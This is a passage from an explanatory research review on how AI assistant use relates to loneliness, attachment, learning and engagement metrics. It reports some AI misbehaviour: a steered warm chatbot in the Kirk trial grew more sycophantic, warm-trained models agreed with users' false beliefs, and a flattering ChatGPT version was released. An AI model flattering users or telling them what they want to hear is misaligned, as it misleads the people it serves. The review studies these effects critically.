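People who had spent more time each day with an AI assistant did not benefit more from giving it up. The estimated change in the effect with greater daily use was 0.002. If every hour of use did the same damage, people who gave up two hours a day should have benefited more than people who gave up twenty minutes. Loneliness did fall further among people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer.

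This weakens the case for measuring harm in minutes per day, but it is not decisive. The margin of error around 0.002, again calculated from the p-value, is about 0.09. If these figures refer to a difference of one standard deviation in daily use, people with above-average use could have benefited nearly twice as much as the average or hardly at all. People also estimated their own daily use, and such estimates are often inaccurate.

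The trial doesn't firmly establish that account age matters more than daily time. The two estimates differ by 0.11, with a margin of error of roughly 0.13 if they are independent. The block reduced loneliness more among long-standing users, but the trial doesn't show that years of use were the reason, because these users were not a random selection of people. Early adopters may have had more friends to go back to.

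Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over time, so removing it changes more of their day. If so, months of habitual use would be a better measure of dose than minutes per day. The idea is reasonable and should be tested in a study designed for that purpose.

### Asking ChatGPT instead of asking Mum

An assistant can displace human contact by taking up time that a person would have spent with others, as in the earlier example of an hour that replaces a phone call. It can also displace contact by answering a question that the person would have asked somebody. A man who asks ChatGPT how to thicken a stew gets his answer in half a minute, but if he had phoned his mother, they might have talked for twenty minutes. The time logged can therefore be much shorter than the conversation it replaced.

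This could explain why daily minutes didn't matter in the withdrawal trial. In 7.7% of the written responses from the fourteen-day group, people explicitly said they had turned to others instead of AI, for example for a recipe. Another 9.2% mentioned free time or fewer distractions. About 42% described better social interactions, about as many described little or no change, and 9% described worse or mixed interactions.

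Anthropic interviewed Claude users, and of the 578 who discussed their relationships, 7% said they now turned to AI instead of asking people for help, according to 虎嗅网. Another 4% said it had replaced some of their emotional exchanges with others, and 5% reported friction or distance. But 48% said AI had not changed their relationships, and some said it had improved them, including 8% who used it to prepare for conversations with other people.

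Zhao and colleagues found that removing the assistant did not significantly change people's working time, and that people met others more. If the assistant's main effect were to increase human contact by finishing work sooner and freeing the evening, removing it should have lengthened working hours and reduced time with others. The difference from the one-day group grew over the fortnight, perhaps because it takes a while to pick up old habits or arrange to see someone.

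The extra contact may have caused the fall in loneliness, but the evidence for this is weaker because the study randomised who lost access to AI, not who then socialised more. Participants who were more satisfied with their social lives after a week tended to be less lonely at the end, as did those who spent more time socialising, though to a smaller extent.

Zhang and colleagues point out that social contact affects both people. When someone takes a problem to a chatbot instead of a friend, the friend also loses a conversation. The friend might not use AI, in which case a survey of AI users would miss that loss.

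### The case for companions

Many people find that talking to an AI makes them feel better, and there is experimental evidence that it does, at least for a while. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, De Freitas and colleagues (2026) found that AI companions can momentarily relieve loneliness about as much as talking to another person. Fang and colleagues cite earlier research in which chatbots reduced loneliness in the short term and may have helped prevent suicides. Helping someone through a bad night is valuable regardless of how companion use affects average loneliness a year later.

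In a second experiment, Li and colleagues (2026), a different group from the team at Meta, compared the effects of a chatbot and a human stranger beyond the first few hours. According to Metko's summary, AI lifted mood immediately, but people reduced loneliness more over time.

These findings are consistent if conversation with a person has a further benefit that builds slowly. Suppose that talking to an AI companion and phoning a friend each reduce loneliness by 3 points for the evening, on some scale. The phone call also reduces the caller's usual loneliness by 0.1 points, because the friend becomes a little more likely to call back. A researcher who measures loneliness at bedtime will find almost no difference between the two. But after thirty evenings of phoning, the caller's usual loneliness will have fallen by 3 points.

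Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower wellbeing among people with limited social networks who sought emotional support from companions. Displacement of human contact is a poor explanation for this result. Isolated people have the least contact to lose, which suggests they should benefit most from the relief a companion offers. They may have been unhappy for the same reasons that they had few people to turn to, or the companion may have made it easier to put off looking for company. These two explanations lead to opposite advice, and a survey of current users can't distinguish them.

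Heavy users don't always fare worse. Fang and colleagues cite research on online games in which the most involved players fared better than lonely people who played casually. Playing with friends every night is a different habit from playing alone to pass the time, even for the same number of hours.

The table shows what each study varied or measured. None of the researchers assigned people to spend different amounts of time with the same assistant, although those in one trial did assign several levels of chatbot warmth.

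| Study | Design | Dose measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folk and Dunn | Four surveys over a year, more than 2,000 adults | Self-reported social use of chatbots | More use preceded more loneliness on one measure but not on a broader one; low connection preceded more use |
| Stanford's first Character.AI study | Survey | Use for companionship | Lower wellbeing among people who mainly wanted companionship |
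| Zhang and colleagues | Two surveys a year apart, 439 people in both | Interaction intensity, companionship use and confiding | Slightly lower wellbeing with continued use |
| Anthropic | Survey of 2,192 people matched to logs; 624 followed up | Minutes, active days and conversations with Claude | Almost no relationship with wellbeing |
| Fang and colleagues | Randomised style and topic, 981 people, four weeks | Minutes per day, chosen by the user | No significant effect of assigned conditions; people who talked longer were lonelier |
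| Guingrich and Graziano | Randomised chatbot use against a control group | Chatbot or no chatbot | No significant overall effect on loneliness or relationships |
| Li and colleagues | Chatbot against human stranger | Type of conversation partner | Quick lift in mood from AI; people better at reducing loneliness over time |
| De Freitas and colleagues | Short-term experiments | AI companion or person | Similar momentary relief from loneliness |
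| Zhao and colleagues | Randomised withdrawal, 625 people | 14 days or 1 day without AI assistants | Loneliness 0.10 standard deviations lower during the block and 0.16 lower two weeks after it |

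## Can people want an AI system more while liking it less?

Researchers who study motivation distinguish *liking*, the pleasure an experience gives, from *wanting*, the drive to have it again. According to *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures*, the two usually rise and fall together, but in addiction people can go on wanting a drug long after it stops giving them pleasure. Return visits, such as opening a chatbot every evening, are better evidence of wanting than of liking, so engagement could hold steady while users enjoy a product less.

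The most direct evidence on AI comes from a four-week trial in which people gradually found a warm chatbot less engaging but grew sadder about parting from it. Both changes were small, and this sadness is probably not "wanting" in the sense addiction researchers use.

### Wanting without pleasure

The distinction between wanting and liking grew out of experiments on rats. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the brain areas that drive the pursuit of rewards. These rats never ate or drank voluntarily, but when researchers put a sweet solution into their mouths, they licked their lips just as other rats do. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food harder without any sign that they enjoyed it more.

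Robinson and Berridge argue that in people vulnerable to addiction, repeated drug use makes this system over-react to reminders of the drug, and that the change can last for years. Wanting then grows while liking falls or stays the same. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed alcohol use disorder wanted alcohol more and more, while their liking for it remained high and stable.

The theory was originally about drugs, though the researchers who proposed it now think something similar happens in some people with behavioural addictions such as compulsive gambling. The effect looks weaker in ordinary app use. *The roles of implicit approach motivation and explicit reward*, a study of social networking sites, found that people who reacted more strongly to the sites' logos reported more wanting and checked the sites more often, but did not report significantly more liking. Yet liking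 predicted time spent on the sites better than wanting did, so most people who keep returning to an app may simply enjoy it.

### How a steering vector sets warmth

Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues tested how a chatbot's warmth affects people by varying it in measured steps, and reported the results in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They used a version of Llama, Meta's openly available language model.

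A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called *activations*, and passes them through a series of layers that each transform them. A *steering vector* is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations at one layer:

new activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

The multiplier λ sets the strength of the vector. At 0 the model behaves normally. At +1 it tells jokes, claims feelings and experiences of its own, and shows interest in a closer relationship. At −1 the researchers subtract the vector, and the model becomes formal and impersonal.

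To set the vector's numbers, Kirk and colleagues collected thousands of pairs of replies. The two replies in each pair answered the same message, but one sought a relationship and the other avoided it. The researchers then adjusted the vector until adding it made the first kind of reply more likely and subtracting it made the second kind more likely.

Braun (2026) warns in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that steering is unreliable for many behaviours and works better on some inputs than others, so Kirk and colleagues had 297 people rate the results. Perceived warmth rose roughly linearly with λ, and the replies remained coherent. The steered model also kept its manner when a simulated user asked it to change, while models given only written instructions to be warm or cold changed easily.

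Changing λ affected the model's sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as well as its warmth. As λ rose from −1.5 to +1.5, a slightly wider range than in the trial, the model's score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% to 89%. Similarly, the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) reports that five other models agreed more with users' false beliefs after researchers trained them to sound warm. People in Kirk's trial may have been responding partly to flattery.

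### Four weeks of weekday conversations

The main trial recruited 2,028 British adults, of whom 1,996 had at least one conversation and 1,820 reached the final session. Participants talked to the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five strengths (−1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 or +1), to emotional topics or debates about government policy, and to a model with or without a memory of earlier conversations. A separate study of 1,506 people tested the same conditions but gave each person only one session, with a follow-up about a month later.

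The table compares the two warm settings with the two cold ones. All the scales run from 0 to 100.

| What people rated | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | 7.4 |
| How likeable it was | 5.4 |
| How helpful it was | 0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling connected and understood | 10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 |
| Reliance on the AI | 2.7 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | 5.8 |
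| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | 14.5 |

In the first conversation, people rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth only 4 points more. Engagement ratings fell by 0.17 points a session for the warm models and rose by 0.19 for the cold ones. Over the month, that is a fall of about 3.2 points and a rise of about 3.6, so slightly more than half of the lost advantage came from higher ratings for the cold models.

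First impressions therefore overstated the lasting advantage of warmth almost threefold. To a company that trains or chooses its models using ratings of single conversations, the cold models would look worse than they would after a month of use. Nobody rated the cold models as less helpful at any stage.

Emotional conversations also lost their appeal. At first, people found them 2.6 points more engaging than conversations about policy, but over the whole month the difference was not significant. People found emotional conversations less helpful, yet they relied on the AI 8.6 points more when having them, about three times the effect of warmth. Whether the AI could remember earlier conversations made no difference to its appeal.

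Appeal and attachment both peaked at a warmth setting of +0.5 and were lower at +1, perhaps because people find it unsettling when a machine claims a rich emotional life. The trial tested only five settings, so the exact peak is unknown. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 commercial and open models and estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was about as warm as the trial's model set to +0.28. That is below the peak, so a company that adjusted warmth to please users would probably have increased it.

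### Four kinds of user

Average liking could fall and average sadness rise without both happening to the same people. So the researchers fitted one trend to each person's ratings of how likeable and engaging the AI was, and another to their sadness at the end of each week, which they used as the measure of wanting. They then sorted people by the directions of the two trends.

| Profile | Liking | Wanting | Share of people |
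|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned engagement | Rising | Rising | 45.2% |
| Aligned disengagement | Falling | Falling | 18.1% |
| Satiation | Rising | Falling | 13.8% |
| Dependency | Falling | Rising | 23.0% |

The 23% in the last row is less alarming than it sounds. Adding the rows shows that liking fell for 41% of people and wanting rose for 68%, so about 28% would show both if the two trends were unrelated. The actual figure is lower because liking and wanting tended to move together.

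The sorting also ignored the size of each change. Suppose one user's liking falls from 80 to 75 while their sadness rises from 30 to 32, and another user's liking rises from 55 to 60. Only the first user counts as dependent, although they still like the AI far more than the second does. Warm models started with higher ratings, so their ratings had more room to fall.

Comparing the randomised groups is more informative. Kirk and colleagues express the difference as a *number needed to harm*, the number of people who must be exposed to something for one extra person to be affected. It was 23 for warm models compared with cold ones, and 11 for warm models in emotional conversations compared with cold models discussing policy.

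The published odds ratios make it possible to work out the approximate shares behind these numbers.

| Comparison | Share with the dependency profile | One extra case per |
|---|---|---|
| Warm against cold models | 25% against 21% | 23 people |
| Warm and emotional against cold and political | 27% against 18% | 11 people |

Even among people who spent a month debating government policy with an impersonal chatbot, nearly a fifth came to want it more while liking it less. Probably not all of them were becoming dependent. Most of the cases in the group that used a warm model would probably have appeared with an impersonal one too.

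The estimates are also imprecise. The margin of error around one in 23, calculated from these shares and the group sizes, runs from about one in 12 to almost no effect. For the combined comparison, it runs from about one in 7 to one in 30. The researchers used one-sided tests, which look for an effect in only one direction. An ordinary two-sided test would put the first result right at the usual threshold for significance and the combined result well past it. So warmth and emotional conversation together probably make this pattern more common, but the pattern is a weak sign of dependency.

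### Is sadness the same as wanting?

The trial's main measure of wanting was agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Robinson and Berridge would probably not accept this as a measure of wanting. They distinguish wanting from the distress people feel when they stop taking a drug, which usually fades within days or weeks. Wanting can last for years, and reminders of the drug can trigger it in someone who feels no distress. A participant could likewise feel sad that the conversations were over without wanting more of them.

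According to *Guidelines for assessment of affect-related constructs*, researchers usually measure wanting in people by seeing how hard they will work for something, or by asking how much they want it right now. The closest equivalent in the trial came at the very end, when researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye, which took extra time for no extra pay. Of the participants, 44% accepted, and they were much sadder about parting than those who declined. But warm models did not produce significantly more goodbyes than cold ones overall. The rate was highest for moderately warm models and was also raised for the coldest. Some people may have said goodbye out of politeness or curiosity.

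The question about seeking AI companionship in the future comes closer to measuring wanting, and warm models raised scores on it. However, someone who has had a pleasant month with a chatbot might reasonably expect to use one again without craving it.

Sadness at parting may also be a normal part of attachment. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, lists four features that psychologists look for in a true attachment: wanting to stay close to someone, turning to them when upset, drawing confidence from them to explore the world, and distress at separation. Dolan describes a review of 12 studies of chatbots and robots, which concluded that the evidence did not show either true attachment or addiction. Julian De Freitas argues in an article from Harvard that users of AI companions do show all four features, citing among other work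 a study of 14 users of the companion app Replika. Kirk's trial measured only separation distress and something close to turning to the AI when upset, so it can't settle that disagreement.

Kirk and colleagues anticipate the objection about ordinary attachment, noting that excitement also fades in healthy human relationships but people come to understand each other better. In the trial, people felt less understood by the AI as the weeks passed, and the decline was faster with warm models. This is a reasonable argument for treating the two kinds of relationship differently, but the decline was modest. The published trends imply that in the fourth week, people with warm models still felt about 9 points more understood than people with cold ones. They also still found their AI more engaging. At the end of the month, people with the more enjoyable AI were on average sadder to leave, as one would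 expect if liking and wanting were still connected.

The timing of the sadness supports the same conclusion. Sadness increased in every group, mainly in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot for good, along with a daily routine and a source of income.

### One session against a month

Kirk and colleagues use the single-session study to argue that repeated exposure matters. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after one session, which implies that roughly 28% did so after one session. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies, and people who sign up for a month of daily conversations may differ from people who agree to a single conversation.

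The studies also measured intentions to seek future companionship at different times. People in the longer trial answered on their last day with the AI, while people in the single-session study answered about a month after their only conversation. A warm model had no significant effect on the second group's intentions, perhaps because one conversation was too little or because its effect had worn off. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found that people who had just shared their feelings with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a human for the next such conversation. They chose immediately afterwards, so the result doesn't show how long the shift lasts. Kirk's trial doesn't show this either, because it had no follow-up after the month ended.

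### No measurable gain in health

After a month, warm models had no discernible effect on emotional health (depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) or social health (loneliness and contact with others) compared with cold models. The difference was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (margin of error −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (−0.02 to 0.10), where higher is better. These ranges are narrow enough to rule out a large average effect of warmth in either direction, at least over four weeks.

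The extra appeal and attachment brought no visible health benefit, though a null result like this is not evidence of harm. Everyone in the longer trial talked to an AI, so comparing warm models with cold ones cannot show whether people would have been better off without a chatbot.

Emotional conversations left people with slightly worse emotional health than political ones did, by 0.06 standard deviations. When the researchers compared both groups with the single-session study, the people who discussed politics seemed to have improved, while those who discussed their feelings had stayed the same. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people who had emotional conversations missed a chance to improve but weren't directly harmed. This is plausible, but it relies on the comparison with the single-session study, which wasn't randomised.

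The sample also came from the general population, and only 4% had used AI for companionship or emotional support every day. Serious harm to a few vulnerable people, or real relief for very lonely people, might not show up in an average over such a group.

### The strength of a feature and the time spent

The dose that Kirk and colleagues varied was the strength of a feature, while Zhao and colleagues varied how long people went without AI assistants and left the assistants' personalities unchanged. Strength and time can vary separately, since someone might spend three hours a day with an impersonal coding assistant or ten minutes with a chatbot that says it misses them. A peak at +0.5 on the warmth scale therefore doesn't show how many minutes of use are best. The narrow margins on health apply only to a schedule that added up to roughly 100 to 200 minutes of conversation over the month.

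The schedule also made it impossible to tell whether people would have come back on their own. They earned £12 an hour, with bonuses for completing each week, so attendance was high whatever they felt about the AI. Outside a trial, people can decide for themselves whether to keep using an AI. In interviews for *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026), some users of AI companions described casual use that grew into emotional reliance, and others stopped when they no longer needed the help. People can also stay attached to a companion while using it less. One participant used theirs much less after getting married but still liked to check on it, comparing it to "a little zoo that lives in my computer".

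Warmth may also change how long people talk. In the four-week ChatGPT trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, people using the more expressive voice spent longer in conversation than people using text. If warmer models have a similar effect, a company that makes its model warmer will also increase the time people spend with it, and Kirk's fixed sessions would have missed most of the combined effect of warmth and extra time.

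## Does using AI more help or hinder learning?

AI can help or hinder learning, depending largely on whether it does the learner's practice for them. The relevant benefit is a skill the person keeps after they stop using the AI, so the fairest test is one taken without it. On such tests, some AI tools have produced clear gains and others clear losses. Most trials tested whether having an AI tool helps, or which kind helps, and very few varied how much people used it.

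### Answers and hints

Suppose a student has 20 maths problems for homework and would get half of them right on her own. She would score 30% on Friday's test without doing any homework, and each problem she works through adds 1.5 points. If a chatbot gives her the answers to 14 problems, she hands in better homework but gets less practice. If it gives her hints, she still works through all 20 and gets 16 right, and each problem might add a little more to her score, say 2 points.

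| | Homework problems right | Problems she worked through | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 | 20 | 60% |
| Answers to 14 problems | 17 | 6 | 39% |
| Hints on every problem | 16 | 20 | 70% |

Each extra answer a student asks for raises her homework score by half a problem on average and lowers her test score by 1.5 points, while extra hints raise both scores. More use therefore harms her learning with a chatbot that gives answers and helps it with one that gives hints, even if she sends both the same number of messages.

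In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) describe another way that handing work to an AI can hinder learning. A student who writes her own essay has a reason to understand the subject, because understanding it improves the essay. If an AI writes the essay, she loses that reason and may also read less carefully.

### Maths practice in a Turkish school

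*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2025) reports the best-known experiment on this question. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school practised maths in four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023. Some had an ordinary chatbot, some had a version that gave teacher-designed hints and withheld the answers, and the rest had no AI. All the students then took an exam without AI.

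KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* gives the results relative to the students without AI.

| | Practice problems solved | Unaided exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Hint-giving chatbot | 127% more | No difference |

Practice scores were a poor guide to learning with either chatbot. The hints prevented the harm, but students who received them did no better in the exam than students who had practised alone, despite solving more than twice as many practice problems. Perhaps the hints gave away too much.

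Both chatbots used GPT-4, which is several generations old. A newer model would make fewer mistakes, which might help students who rely on it to explain a method, but more reliable answers make copying more attractive. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports an experiment with the newer GPT-5 in which 354 people solved fraction problems. One group had the AI for the first 12 problems but not the last three, while the other group worked without it throughout. The people who had used AI did worse on the last three and gave up more readily. They are unlikely to have forgotten fractions in a few minutes, so the result may have more to do with effort than with skill.

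### Learning a new programming library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a similar test with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio. Half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o, another old model, which could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

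Anthropic, which employs Tamkin and supported Shen through a fellowship, reports that the AI group scored about 50% on the quiz and the other group about 67%. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The effect size was 0.74, with a margin of error from roughly 0.2 to 1.3, so the direction of the effect is much clearer than its size. The AI group was not significantly faster, although everyone in it finished both tasks and four people in the other group did not.

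The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which was probably useful practice. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gap lasted.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
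|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

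The people who kept asking the assistant to fix or check their code sent 5 to 15 messages each and learned least. The people who had it write everything also did badly but sent few messages, so the number of messages would be a poor predictor of who had learned. These groups were tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so weaker programmers may have relied on it more.

### An ordinary chatbot that helped

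Unrestricted access doesn't always reduce learning. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Those allowed to use AI, mostly ChatGPT, scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test straight afterwards, an effect size of 0.28. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead (0.21), though that difference was just short of statistical significance. Rule-breaking during the first test might explain about a fifth of the immediate gain, but nobody broke the rules in the second session.

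Most of the students who used AI had it explain things, and they kept most of their advantage. The 9% who only had it do the work submitted essays that were 1.5 standard deviations better in the first session, but a week later, writing without AI, they did no better than students who had never had it. That group was probably only six or seven people, but results were mostly similar in experiments that assigned the type of help. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that steered learners towards using the same tool as a tutor, and in four of them this raised later test scores, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations.

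The students couldn't easily tell how much they had learned. Those with AI scored higher but didn't rate their own knowledge any higher, so the fall in how capable Claude users felt is weak evidence that they became less capable.

The fixed study period may also have protected them. Students with AI spent less of the period writing and more reading and searching, whereas at home they could have finished early and stopped. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a study of a commercial learning platform, found that students spent less time on maths problems after ChatGPT appeared and learned less from them. The study wasn't an experiment, but Contractor and Reyes describe a similar pattern among Chinese secondary students, with the losses from AI concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest. Homework is a poor fit for OpenAI's view that less time in a product is often a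 sign that it worked.

### Three trials that disagree

Three large trials reported in 2026 took AI tutors into ordinary classes and got very different results.

| Trial | What the AI group had | What the other group had | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, 1,763 pupils | Teacher-led maths lessons with Google's Gemini for eight weeks | Standard maths lessons | 0.26 on a maths test |
| Tennessee, 18 middle schools | Khan Academy maths practice with its AI tutor, Khanmigo | Usual remedial maths, often with other software | 0.06 to 0.08 per school year on a maths test |
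| University of Maryland, 2,379 students | An AI tutor built into the course | The course without the tutor | −0.37 in final grades, among sections of the same course |

In the first trial, Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), pupils worked in pairs on lessons their teachers had prepared. They sought direct answers in only 5% of conversations. Classes in the AI group spent about 15 hours using Gemini on average, and Google and Fab AI report that "the more that students engaged with Guided Learning, the more they benefited". Google makes Gemini, but an outside company wrote and ran the tests.

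The trial randomised access, not hours, so it can't establish whether more use causes more learning. Google and Fab AI estimate that each hour added 0.016 standard deviations, which is roughly the average gain divided by the average number of hours. This assumes that every hour helps equally, and at that rate 12 hours would add 0.19. They also estimate that completing 12 hours added 0.38, which is roughly the average gain divided by the share of pupils who got that far (69%). This assumes that pupils who did fewer than 12 hours gained nothing. The second estimate for 12 hours is twice the first because the assumptions differ, and the trial can't show which assumption is closer to the truth.

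The same access also helped pupils who started above average far more than those who started below. The estimates imply a gain of about 0.45 for a pupil who started one standard deviation above average and about 0.06 for a pupil who started one standard deviation below.

In the Tennessee trial, pupils practised for about half an hour a week but hardly used the AI tutor, Khanmigo. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports that the median pupil messaged it on a third of practice days, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions that included a mistake. Pupils did not message it noticeably more when Khan Academy made it open automatically in January 2026. The gain per hour of practice was close to earlier estimates for the same platform without AI, so the trial provides little evidence about what more tutoring would do.

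Oreopoulos and Low report one hint that the benefits of the whole programme plateau. During the second year, pupils new to the programme improved more (0.22) than pupils who had already had a year of it (0.09). They treat this result as exploratory because it comes from a smaller, selected group.

Liu, Sweet and colleagues found in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* that the Maryland tutor reduced students' activity on the course website by 0.90 standard deviations. Students may have skipped readings and exercises because they expected the tutor to teach them what they missed. If so, even students who rarely opened it could have been harmed, and the harm would depend more on what they stopped doing than on how long they used the tutor. Final grades also measure skill less directly than an unaided exam does, especially if they include marks for coursework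 or participation. Across all courses the loss was 0.29, with weaker statistical support.

University students can learn more with AI when instructors design the tools for their own classes. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain of 0.32 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.06 to 0.59, mostly on supervised pen-and-paper exams. Teachers in Sierra Leone also planned how pupils would use AI, and this planning may matter more than the learners' age.

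### Has anyone varied the amount?

*AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) reports an experiment in which 334 university students preparing for an economics exam were randomly assigned to a textbook alone, a textbook with an AI tutor throughout, or a textbook with a tutor that became available only after 10 minutes of reading. Students who had the tutor throughout scored significantly higher than those who had to wait, so more access helped, at least within one study session. Part of the benefit may have come from being able to ask questions earlier, since someone stuck on the first page may benefit most from asking straight away.

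Researchers can also randomise encouragement to use a tool. In a Stanford study of an AI reading tutor, schools gave some young children a human tutor to keep them working with the software. Oreopoulos and Low report that this raised use without raising achievement. But according to LA School Report, the children averaged only about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, instead of the planned two 30-minute sessions. The increase in use was probably too small to test whether more use improves learning.

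A third approach is to require more practice. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, gave more than 6,000 middle-school pupils practice software with or without an AI tutor. After a mistake, half of each group had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. FutureEd reports that pupils learned slightly more when they had both the tutor and this rule. The rule increased the practice pupils had to do themselves, which is different from increasing their time with the AI.

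None of these experiments assigned learners to several amounts of time with the same AI tutor, so how learning changes with the amount of use remains unknown. Probably no single amount is best, because an hour of copying answers and an hour of getting hints have opposite effects.

### Finished tasks and lasting skills

A café owner who doesn't read French has an AI translate a weekly letter from her French supplier. Twenty translations help her about twenty times as much as one, and she doesn't mind that she never learns French. Her nephew has a French exam in June. If he has the AI translate the same twenty letters, his usage record will look identical to hers, but he may end up less prepared than if he had struggled through five of them himself.

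More use of an AI system can mean more value for someone who wants tasks finished, as long as there are tasks worth doing, though spending more time on each task is still a drawback. If the person wants to learn, what matters is what they can do afterwards, and a good tutor should make itself less necessary for each skill it teaches. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) makes a related distinction between using the capability people already have and forming new capability, and argues that the first is much easier to see in records of AI use.

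Many people want both to finish their work and to learn from it. A programmer might need a feature finished by Friday and then have to maintain it for two years. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the people who asked the AI only about concepts took 2.5 minutes longer than those who had it write everything, but scored 26 percentage points higher on the quiz. The groups were small, but the result suggests that the slower method is better for code the programmer will have to maintain. She may as well save the time on a script she will run only once.

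People can sometimes learn from finished work too. Contractor and Reyes cite a study in which using an AI drafting assistant improved senior patent lawyers' later work without it, but not junior lawyers'. Perhaps the senior lawyers already knew enough to see why a draft was good.

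## What goes wrong when an assistant is optimised for use?

An assistant that solves problems quickly gives people less reason to come back. A company that picks the version people use most can therefore end up with a less helpful one, even if nobody there wants to harm users. Microsoft saw this in a test of its search engine. OpenAI made a related mistake in 2025, when it released a flattering version of ChatGPT partly because people who tried it liked it.

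### Two versions of an assistant

Suppose a company tests two versions of an assistant on separate groups of 100 people, each with one problem to solve. Version A solves the problem for 60 people in three sessions each, while the other 40 keep trying for ten sessions. Version B solves it for only 30 people, also in three sessions each, while the other 70 keep trying for ten.

| | Version A | Version B |
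|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 60 | 30 |
| Sessions from people it helped | 180 | 90 |
| Sessions from people it failed | 400 | 700 |
| Total sessions | 580 | 790 |

A company that judged the test by the number of sessions would release Version B, which gets 36% more sessions but helps half as many people.

The outcome depends on what people do when the assistant fails them. If they gave up after two sessions, A would get 260 sessions and B 230, and the same test would pick the better version. The outcome also depends on whether satisfied people return with new problems. If each of them came back more than seven times during the test, A would get more total sessions than B.

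Session counts are most misleading when people care enough about a problem to keep trying after an unhelpful answer, and when the test ends before satisfied users need help with something else. Someone who can't sleep will probably try again more often than someone who wants a recipe.

### Worse results, more searches

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a Bing experiment in which a bug gave one group of users very poor search results. Searches per person rose by more than 10% and revenue per person by more than 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more ads because the ads now looked more relevant than the results.

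Bing's executives had set two main long-term goals, a larger share of all web searches and more revenue per search. The bug was a great success by the short-term figures. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices and takes in more money until its customers go elsewhere.

To find a better measure, they split the number of searches into three parts:

searches per month = users per month × sessions per user × searches per session

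An experiment fixes the number of users in each group, so that number can't be used to compare versions. Searches per session, where a session ends after 30 minutes without activity, should usually fall as a search engine improves, because people find answers sooner. But they also fall when people give up. The Bing team therefore made sessions per user a key measure in scoring experiments, assuming that satisfied people come back more often. It would have preferred to count tasks per user, but had no good way to identify a task.

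This solution suits search because people whose searches fail often try again within minutes, in the same session. But a person with a lasting problem may return to an assistant for days, and each failed attempt adds a session, as with version B. Meta's classifier for returns within six hours has the same weakness.

### Goodhart's law

The Bing bug illustrates *Goodhart's law*, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. Across ordinary versions of a product, more use may well go with more benefit, because people abandon products that don't work. But a company that tests hundreds of changes and keeps those with the most use will also keep some that raise use for other reasons, such as a change that makes answers stop just short of what the person needs.

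For example, suppose use is the sum of two unrelated qualities, usefulness and stickiness, that both follow bell curves, and that stickiness varies three times as much between versions of the assistant. If a company picks a version with unusually high use, on average 90% of the extra use will come from stickiness. The chosen version will probably still be slightly more useful than average, but if stickiness does any harm, the company could easily make its users worse off.

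### Longer sessions, less benefit

A company can make this mistake even if it only wants to make its users happy. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare an online platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it, though the guest may have been hoping somebody would take the bowl away.

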